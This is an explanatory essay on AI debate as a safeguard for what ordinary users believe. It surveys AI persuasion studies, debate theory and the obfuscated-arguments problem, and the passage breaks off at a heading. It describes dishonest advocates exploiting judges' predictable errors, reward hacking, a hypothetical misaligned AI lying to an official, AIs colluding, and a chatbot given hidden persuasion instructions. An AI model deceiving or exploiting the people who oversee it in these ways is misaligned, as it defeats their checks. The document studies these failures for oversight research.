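# Two-sided AI debate as a safeguard for what non-expert users believe

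## What two-sided AI debate is and what it should protect against

In two-sided AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and someone else reads the exchange and decides between them. AI safety researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer check. AI systems now persuade people better than skilled humans do, so debate has since also attracted interest as a possible way to protect the public, who would hear two opposed systems instead of one.

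Suppose a user asks whether homemade cloth masks block virus-carrying aerosols less well than surgical masks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) uses this claim as an example of one that people can get wrong even when they hold the accepted view of masks in general. An ordinary assistant gives one answer and the reasons it selects. In a debate, one system argues that the claim is true, another argues that it is false, and each can attack the other's evidence. The study tested this with 68 people on a range of COVID-19 claims. Participants gave an answer, rated their confidence, followed three rounds of argument in which they could question either system, and then answered again.

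An *advocate* is an AI system that argues one side (research papers often say "debater"). The *judge* reads the exchange and gives a verdict, and may be a person or an AI model weaker than the advocates. A *user* is a person who reads a debate to form their own belief, and whose verdict is not used for anything else.

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers usually give that AI the false answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates one model's output and nobody argues back. But consultancy is a poor stand-in for the assistants people use on their phones, which are usually right more than half the time. Showing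 that debate beats one unreliable advocate therefore leaves open whether it would also beat one assistant built to be accurate, which is the more important question for the public.

### Training a model and informing a reader

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the original idea for AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Human feedback stops working as a training signal once a model knows more than the people who grade it. In debate, two copies of a model argue over a question and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winning side, so over many rounds the model shifts towards whatever kind of argument wins. Quanta Magazine reports that Irving likened this to self-play, in which chess and Go programs improve by playing against themselves. If honest arguments win more often because lies are harder to defend, the model learns honesty from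 a judge who could not have answered the question alone.

The language models of 2018 were too weak for a real trial, so the three researchers used pictures. Two models saw the same image of a 5. One argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model, the judge. The researchers left debates in ordinary language with human judges for later work.

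Other teams have since trained language models through debate, and Carro and colleagues summarise the results. Self-play training made judges more accurate. Reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the advocates also learned judge exploitation, winning through the judge's predictable errors instead of correct argument. In 2026, researchers reported the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

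When a member of the public reads a debate, the result that matters is what the reader believes, since no model needs to learn from the verdict. In training, a judge who is right 60% of the time can still be useful, provided the errors are random and cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but a reader reaches only one verdict and keeps it. A laboratory can also replace a bad judge or pool several, and Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges with various voting rules. Nobody can replace a user who arrives with a strong and mistaken opinion. Predictable errors do harm in both settings. In training, the model learns to exploit them. In public use, a reader who leans towards what they already believed may end up there even if neither advocate tried to take advantage of that leaning.

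The experiments with human judges are the best evidence about the public. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 human participants and, like Rahman and colleagues, used models that learned nothing during the experiment. People stated a belief, followed an argument and stated their belief again, which is close to what a user would do. The main difference is effort, because participants in the COVID-19 study were paid and spent about eleven minutes on each claim, and someone who wants a quick answer about masks is unlikely to do the same. Experiments with AI judges are much weaker evidence about the public, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but did not reliably help weaker models.

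The theory behind debate only partly applies to a public service built today. It predicts that honesty wins when the advocates have gone through many rounds of competitive training, but such a service would more likely instruct an existing assistant to argue a side. Carro and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and had to add a rule that each advocate keep to a consistent position. Developers fine-tune such models to be truthful, so without the rule the two advocates might have ended up saying the same thing in different words.

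### How well AI systems persuade

The case for protecting users rests on recent measurements of AI persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes what is probably the largest public study, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 language models. Their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Models that included more facts in their answers moved people further, while tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference.

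In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than random members of the public did. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation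 by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage to the quantity of information it gave. Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half to do so, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of *accurate* claims predicted the effect less well. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

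This is the strongest empirical reason to want a second advocate. If readers cannot pick out the false claims among 37, they need something else to do it, and an opposing AI is fast enough and has that task. But the same finding suggests a simpler remedy. Limiting length and speed removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters, without anyone arguing the other side. It did not make the AI harmless, since those debaters still moved people by almost 10 points. Carro and colleagues limited their advocates to 100 words a turn to keep readers' attention. If a debate with short turns protects people better than an unrestricted assistant does, some of the benefit may come from the short turns. Two advocates at full length would double the number of claims readers face.

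Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

All these participants had agreed to a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and let 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of them were given a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard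 deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the hidden persuasion moved answers by 1 percentage point and the open argument by 21.

Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom arose. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject. Those who did still changed their views far less than people in the open conversation. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation against 212 in the open one, which fits the finding that persuasion depends mainly on quantity. People also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A determined company might have a larger effect, since Velez and colleagues kept their instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade. But they also chose an issue on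 which opinions should be easy to shift, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

Judging by the two experiments, the danger is greatest when a person has a long conversation about a single question with an AI system that argues for one side. Debate suits that situation because a second advocate can address the same question. It offers little protection against a stray remark about basic income in a chat about household budgets, where no one has asked a question that two advocates could dispute. Debate also requires people's attention, and Simon counts the difficulty of getting it among the bottlenecks that limit AI persuasion. A user who won't discuss politics with one chatbot is unlikely to read a political debate between two.

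### Who has proposed competing advocates

IBM was promoting a version of the idea for the public by June 2018, a month after Irving and his colleagues published theirs, with Project Debater, a system that argued against human debaters. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* suggested that it could present the arguments for and against public policies and become a sounding board free of human bias. The IBM researcher Ranit Aharonov said in Engadget's *IBM’s Project Debater is an AI that's ready to argue* that it would "help break the echo chamber effect". The reporter Chuong Nguyen listed legislators, lawyers and executives among the people IBM had in mind. In these plans one system writes both cases, so neither side has an opponent with a reason to expose its mistakes.

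In the following years, writers who worried about AI persuasion mostly considered safeguards other than debate. Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), preferred assistants certified as truthful and filters that screen out manipulative content. *Artificial Influence* (2023) considered bans, labels on AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would give complete protection.

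Interest in debate as a source of advice is more recent. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden listed it among methods that might get excellent advice from AI systems on urgent decisions, including decisions about AI itself. He suspected that debate might work differently on controversial topics than on technical ones and wanted researchers to test it there, which Rahman and colleagues went on to do. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that rival political factions should each have AI advisers that they had built or audited themselves. He hopes mainly that these advisers will agree. If each side trains its system to predict the world accurately, he expects the systems to give the same answers, which would be a signal even to people who cannot follow the details. He thinks a contest between "factional fact checkers" is better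 than no debate, because it imposes some discipline, but worse than one system that everybody can rely on.

The proposal closest to a defence against hostile AI is meant to protect officials. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from 2026, imagines a politician whose trusted AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal, with supporting evidence from staff and think tanks that relied on the same AI. The post recommends placing AI systems with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, but its author has limited confidence that this would work. The systems might collude, and an official who sees them disagree might fail to act, side with a favourite, or dismiss the disagreement as a glitch.

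AI systems can now argue well enough for two-sided debate. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that can win a full competitive policy debate, whereas Project Debater needed a shortened format. People disagree about how such advocates would affect listeners. Supporters of debate argue that the truth has a built-in advantage because refuting a lie takes less work than defending one. Critics answer that a dishonest advocate can make a false argument too long for anyone to refute. Another argument for debate is that people who have heard both sides are harder to mislead afterwards. Some expect the more persuasive advocate to win, whichever side is true. Others fear that opposing voices will polarise people or leave them in doubt about matters that the evidence has settled. The main alternative is to give people a single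 assistant built to be accurate.

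## The argument that refuting a lie is easier than defending one

The case for debate depends on a claim in *AI safety via debate*: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving, Christiano and Amodei said that experiments would have to test this claim in each setting. If it holds, two advocates who want to win should both end up telling the truth, because whoever lies will lose to an opponent who points it out.

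### The rules of the game

Both advocates see a question, and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one advocate's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to let the other's mistakes pass. The three researchers considered rewarding both advocates when both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then agree on a consistent lie.

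In the 2018 design, each advocate picks its own answer, so neither has to lie, and if both pick the true one they have little to argue about. An ordinary user might never see a debate, because the advocates need only state their answers once training is over. A public service that assigns one advocate to each side, however, forces one of them to defend a falsehood whenever the question has a true answer.

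### How a dispute narrows

In the paper's first example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One advocate, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins.

A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without hearing about expedited passports. The debate therefore continues until one advocate gives up, however sure the judge already feels. It also leaves out most of what could be said about the two places. If Alice then proposes Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

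In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, described another way the same debate could go. Alice objects that Bali is too hot, and Bob replies that this person prefers being too hot to being too cold. Alice then says that Alaska is pleasant in summer, but she loses again when Bob points out that it is January. If Alice is good at predicting which line of argument will serve her best, her loss on the passport is evidence that she would have lost on the weather too, so a short debate can stand in for a very long one.

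In the paper's image game, two people look at a photograph and argue about whether it shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph. Each player may reveal one pixel, and only the revealed pixels are guaranteed to be true. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that, so he says that the animal is a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to explain that away as well, and the argument narrows until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals to win the game.

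Although each player can reveal only one pixel, Alice can describe as many others as she likes, and if she misdescribes one, Bob can reveal that pixel to prove it. If he reveals nothing, he has in effect accepted her description. But revealing a pixel only settles its colour. If both players agree that a spot is dark, but one says it is the animal's nose and the other says it is fur on the chest, revealing it will not help. In many public arguments, both sides likewise accept the figures but disagree about what they mean.

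People at OpenAI played the game informally, and the honest player usually won. This may be partly because people are slow to make up lies. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that a judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is easy for someone describing a real picture and hard for someone inventing one. An AI system may not have this difficulty. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some support to this worry. In one of its experiments, arguing for the true answer helped human persuaders more than AI persuaders, and the paper suggests that the advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive.

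### Why a false claim should be hard to defend

Suppose an advocate argues that homemade cloth masks block virus-carrying aerosols as well as surgical masks do. She offers three supporting claims: the fabric filters as well, the mask fits as closely, and laboratory results carry over to everyday use. If these claims together would prove the conclusion, and the conclusion is false, at least one of them must be false. Her opponent challenges the claim about fabric, which is false. She then has to support it with further claims, at least one of which is also false, perhaps the claim that a certain study found equal filtration. Eventually they are disputing something the judge can look up, such as a number in that study.

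If every claim needs three others to support it, and the argument goes four levels down, the full case contains 120 supporting claims, 81 of them at the bottom. The judge follows a single path through this tree, reading the three claims offered at each level, twelve in all, and checking one at the end. With eight levels there would be 6,561 claims at the bottom, but the judge would read 24 and still check one. An honest advocate can let the opponent choose any path, because every path ends in a true claim. A liar's case has at least one false claim at the bottom, and the opponent will steer towards it.

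This works only if the opponent knows where the false claim is. If one claim in 81 is false and the opponent chooses at random, the path will reach it on average once in 81 debates. A dishonest advocate can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a long argument that contains an error neither side can efficiently locate.

Evidence on public questions is also looser than the tree suggests. A conclusion about masks may rest on dozens of studies and survive the loss of several. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers support it. If Alice lists two thirds of the papers as support when no more than half support the claim, she has falsely listed at least one sixth of all the papers. An opponent who checks one listed paper at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of catching her (1/6 divided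 by 2/3). Ten such checks would catch her about 94% of the time.

If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single false entry could overturn the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let the opponent win by showing that an argument is this fragile. They proved that for questions that break down into less fragile arguments, honesty is each advocate's best strategy whatever the other does.

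An opponent is less likely to catch a lie as the argument gets deeper. With a one in four chance at each of four levels, an opponent who has no idea where the lie is might catch it only once in 256 debates. That is still far better than checking everything, since four levels with 99 papers each would contain about 96 million items. But while a developer can run hundreds of debates on one question during training, a user will read only one.

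### What a weak judge can settle

*AI safety via debate* supports the intuition with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The theorem replaces the human judge with a simple program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows as a fixed power of the question's length. This is usually manageable, whereas exponential running time can double with every added symbol.

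If one AI system proposes an answer and the program only has to check it, the program can settle any question in the class NP, which contains questions whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to verify, like the solution to a large sudoku. The answer to question *q* is yes if ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*), meaning that some *x* makes the judge, H, output yes. The three researchers compare this to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model can do things its human judge cannot, as long as the judge can recognise a good result.

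With an opponent, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. The formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), which reads "there exists an *x* such that for every *y* the judge says yes". More turns add more alternations, so Alice needs a statement such that, for every reply Bob could make, she has another statement, and so on until the verdict. Similarly, White has a forced win in chess when White has an answer to every defence Black could try.

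If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate settles every problem in PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a manageable amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time. One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. She must also say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above, and the two figures must add up to her total. At least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and Alice claims that, say, 999,999 is prime. The judge can see that it is divisible by three. The judge has done about 20 additions and one check instead of testing a million numbers.

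A judge can decide a debate by reading very little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analysed debates in which one advocate writes out an entire computation, the other points to a step that does not follow, and the judge checks only that step. They found that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the input's length. They put the number at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

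These theorems assume optimal play, meaning that both advocates always find the best statement available, however much computation that takes. In the prime example, Bob has to know the true counts. The theorems also assume that the judge makes no mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the honest advocate in the 2018 theorem might have to take exponentially many steps, which no real system could do. They designed rules under which an honest advocate with realistic computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. But the advocates must be able to write out reasoning that a careful person could in principle check in full.

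The 2023 paper also gives a theoretical reason for using two advocates instead of one. A well-known theorem shows that a weak checker can verify a very long computation by questioning a single powerful system. But the theorem requires every step to be defined mathematically, so it fails when some steps depend on human judgement, which the checker can consult but cannot analyse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that competition between two systems makes efficient checking possible in these cases. This is a good reason to use debate in training, but a weaker reason to show debates to the public, because human readers make mistakes that the checker in the proof does not, and the 2018 paper calls its complexity results "analogies only".

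Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled a judge somewhat closer to a real reader. This judge reasons perfectly and can verify any single fact, but will hear only a limited number of them. Lying about a fact does not help an advocate, because the opponent would expose it, so both advocates state only true facts and compete by choosing which ones. If the question depends on no more facts than one advocate has time to state, the honest advocate can present them all and the judge reaches the truth. If it depends on more, the judge may end up far from the truth without hearing a false statement. This matters for most policy questions, because they depend on more facts than anyone will read in one sitting.

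### The digit experiment of 2018

In the 2018 experiment with pictures of digits, the judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When the honest and dishonest advocates chose the six pixels instead, this rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar could wait and see which wrong answer the pixels favoured, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%.

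OpenAI's announcement of *AI safety via debate* explained the result by saying that an image probably contains more pixels that point convincingly to the truth than to a lie. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) starts from the similar idea that the right side of a debate will usually have more and better arguments. The liar's successes were mostly false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers thought this was probably because the advocates could reveal only pixels with ink on them. Showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink helps prove that a digit is not an 8, but the rules did not allow that.

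None of this is much evidence about people. The classifier that acted as judge did not start out favoring any digit. The advocates used no language, so they could not win by writing well, and they could not lie about a pixel. They chose each move by simulating thousands of games against the judge itself, so they could test how it would react. The advocates could also see evidence that the judge could not, which was a substitute for reasoning better than the judge. Irving later told Quanta Magazine that researchers still need to ask in what way the advocates know more, since being able to see a text is different from being good at reasoning or knowing how to wire a house.

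### What the argument requires of human judges

For the argument to work with a member of the public, that person has to do several things that the theorems take for granted:

- They must be able to check the last small claim. Two advocates cannot usefully debate a coin toss that the judge will never see. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares competitive debate to what economists call cheap talk: statements cost nothing, the speakers want to persuade, and the judge may do just as well by ignoring them. A checkable fact gives the judge something else to go on. In the mask example, somebody has to open the study and find the number.
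- They must notice when an advocate has refuted a point, and understand what follows. In the 2018 game, one refuted point is enough to lose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei worried that a judge who had found one of Bob's points emotionally convincing might go on believing it after Alice exposed another of his points as misleading.
- They must not reward style. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the instructions to an AI judge of mathematical answers include ignoring persuasive language. They also tell it to reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, because the advocate might have made the result up. A service could give users the same advice, but it could not make them follow it.
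- They must keep reading until the advocates have finished, even if they feel certain after the second turn.

The first requirement may be less demanding than it looks. *AI safety via debate* imagines a judge assessing a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar field. One advocate, Alice, says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the two advocates narrow the dispute to one small inference. The judge may be able to see that the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept, without knowing what all the words mean. The researchers expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether an advocate could slip in a step that only looks logical.

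Irving and Askell argued that machine learning research alone cannot tell us whether people meet these requirements. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* they described debate as an amplifier. It may improve the conclusions of judges who give up their biases when someone points them out, but worsen those of judges who welcome anything that confirms a bias, because the advocates will learn to supply it. They suspected that debate works only when judges are above some threshold of ability, but did not know whether people are above it. They added that the threshold might vary by question, in which case even strong judges could fail on many questions.

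Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as both debaters and the judge, on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. The liars need to be skilled, since otherwise honesty may win only because nobody has learned to lie well. Irving and Askell tried this informally with experts in theoretical computer science. In one debate, a layperson who had watched the whole exchange sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never realised this and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert. Two debates prove very little, but they suggest that a user who can only read a finished transcript is at a disadvantage.

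More recent theory allows for mistakes by the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes letting the advocate who attacks a claim overrule a small share of the human judge's answers, so that the advocate defending it can win only with an argument that would survive some human error. The method assumes that people are wrong on only a small share of questions, but trained advocates might steer the debate towards those questions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, also list reliable human input among their main assumptions. They consider only questions about AI research, leave out any that involve value judgements, and still conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case that debate training makes a system safe. Their plan therefore excludes the kind of question people ask when they want help with immigration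 or universal basic income.

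## False arguments too long to refute

Lies are easy to refute only if an opponent can find the false step. In experiments with human debaters in 2019 and 2020, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it is the main objection that supporters of debate have raised themselves.

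### Debates about physics puzzles

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the first debates, which a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one answer clearly worse than the other, before a judge who did not understand the problem. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. (It stays the same.) The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

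The debates did not work very well. The first judges were online workers, who tended to rush. The team then brought in very capable and motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates were still unreliable after about an hour. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from their weak points. By then the team had dropped its plan to compare debate with a single explanation, so the results show that debate fell short of a high standard, but not whether it worked better than a single explanation.

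The team responded with stricter rules. Each debater made a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one objection. This continued until the judge had a single narrow point to settle. Dishonest debaters then used vague wording so that they could later claim to have meant whatever suited them. To stop this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when it made a statement. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. Developers can copy a language model this way, but human debaters had to rely on a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate.

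These rules made evasion harder, but they also let an argument stand if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. Dishonest debaters could exploit this by making arguments too big for anyone to check. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, as far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found the errors.

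### How an error disappears among sound steps

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and an expert judges each step 99% likely to be sound. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The expert would therefore accept any single step even though the argument as a whole probably fails.

To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the expert would need to be about 99.9% sure of each step. Few judges can make such fine distinctions. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped, the debaters' largest disagreement about any lowest-level claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

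A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. She picks a related claim that is about as likely to be true as false. She asserts the claim, and that if it is true, her conclusion follows. If the conclusion is false, then in formal logic exactly one of these two statements is false, but she cannot tell which without knowing whether the claim is true. She then supports each statement in the same way, using another uncertain claim, and has four statements, one of which is false. After seven rounds she has 128, and each is more than 99% likely to be true.

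In the prime-counting debate, Bob won because he knew which half of the numbers Alice had miscounted. Barnes and Christiano gave an example in which he would not know, using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a code-breaking challenge. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A liar says that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that errors in her own proof would be easy to find, but she could not use that explanation against the physics arguments.

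Telling judges to distrust long arguments would not solve the problem, because some true conclusions need them. If an honest debater gives 100 sound steps, a liar can answer that there is probably a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears much the same exchange as when the liar gives the long argument and the honest debater objects. Barnes and Christiano also thought that experts can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check to the same standard. An expert's confidence may come from experience with many similar cases, which is hard to turn into steps.

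### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids the problem by not splitting the argument into branches. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step he considers wrong, and a person judges that step. Bob does not have to guess which branch contains the error, because he can inspect every step with about as much computation as Alice used. If human judgements are consistent, the honest side always wins.

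There is also a version of debate for judgements on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and she leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. She must also predict what share of people would agree that the method is flawed, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

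This version requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to individual judgements. Suppose that shifting the probability of every judgement by one percentage point shifts the probability of the conclusion by at most *K* points. The number of human judgements needed then grows with *K*² and, for a given *K*, doesn't depend on the length of the argument. If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, *K* can be as high as 100. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the published proof require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A tighter proof would surely need far fewer, but the number may still be large. The proof also guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning any one debate. Repeating the debate raises that figure, but this is more useful to a developer than to a reader.

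Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that this method would also require an AI system defending a large computer program to document why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They therefore returned to branching arguments and changed what the opponent has to do.

### Putting a probability on each claim

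In prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) divides her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob (the estimator) estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to say which is false. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The next round is about that claim, and a person judges the final round. Alice gains points when Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she named, and loses points when they are wrong in the other direction.

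Suppose exactly one of the 100 steps in Alice's argument is wrong, and she does not know which. Bob says that her conclusion is false and that each step is 99% likely to be sound. These two claims are consistent. To score well, Alice must name a step for which 99% is badly wrong. Any step she picks will probably be sound, so Bob's estimate will be off by one percentage point and she will gain almost nothing.

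Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can keep a lying Alice's score low on average across many questions, without using much more computation than she does. This holds only if Alice makes a few claims at a time, because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of claims. Alice and Bob must also be similar systems. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving said that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob could not defend against.

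An honest Alice is sure to do well only if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable. Stability is measured by a number ρ, such that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. If the question is whether most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. If 100 steps must all hold, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion completely.

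These rules reject a true claim when the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and think people should distrust arguments that are so sensitive to imprecise judgements. Barnes admired the mathematics, but replied that the rules did not solve her original examples. She had always been asking how to tell an honest long argument from a dishonest one, and the rules reject both.

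The 2025 proof also contained an error, because it defined stability by the probability of each claim given the earlier ones. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each claim taken separately.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train models in this way, which had poor results. The experiments used small open models, with one to eight billion parameters, and questions about long reading passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover barely changed, and the smaller claims drifted away from the original question. These results provide little evidence for or against the theory, as Guan and Hou acknowledge. Their models were far weaker than the advocates a public service would use, and the debates were too shallow to test hidden errors.

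### Ruling out fragile arguments

The 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues lets Bob win by exposing a fragile argument. Otherwise, he picks one of Alice's claims at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on her claims, but not which of them are false. The condition is the same stability number ρ, but the guarantee is stronger than for prover-estimator debate because it covers every question. Prover-estimator debate could still fail on some questions while working well on average.

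Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better, provided that the advocates can consult human judgement but not analyse how it works. For an argument with four levels and a ρ of 4 at each, Bob and the judge must between them check at least 205 claims at the bottom to be right 90% of the time. An AI opponent that could predict how people would judge each claim could do most of this checking before the user arrived, then show the user one false claim. If it found no false claim, the user would have to trust that it had checked.

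Stability may even make the second advocate unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents methods for checking a single AI system's work when some steps depend on human judgement. One of them works if the result would survive errors in a small share of those judgements. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate handled human judgement by having two systems compete, so the newer method weakens the theoretical case for a second advocate on some of the questions where debate works best.

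### How little a judge has to read

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. If Alice's written-out computation has *s* elementary steps, each of which combines two earlier values, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which step Bob disputes and three more for that step's two inputs and its output. The total is at most log₂ *s* + 3, or about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and choosing at random what to read lowers that minimum by only about three bits.

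This means that a much longer argument need not take a busy reader much longer to judge. But the proof assumes optimal play, which requires Bob to find the wrong step, and in an obfuscated argument he cannot. The proof also assumes that the judge knows in advance how all the steps fit together, whereas a person who turns straight to one disputed sentence about mask fabric must first work out what it means and why it matters.

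### An untrained reader and ordinary prose

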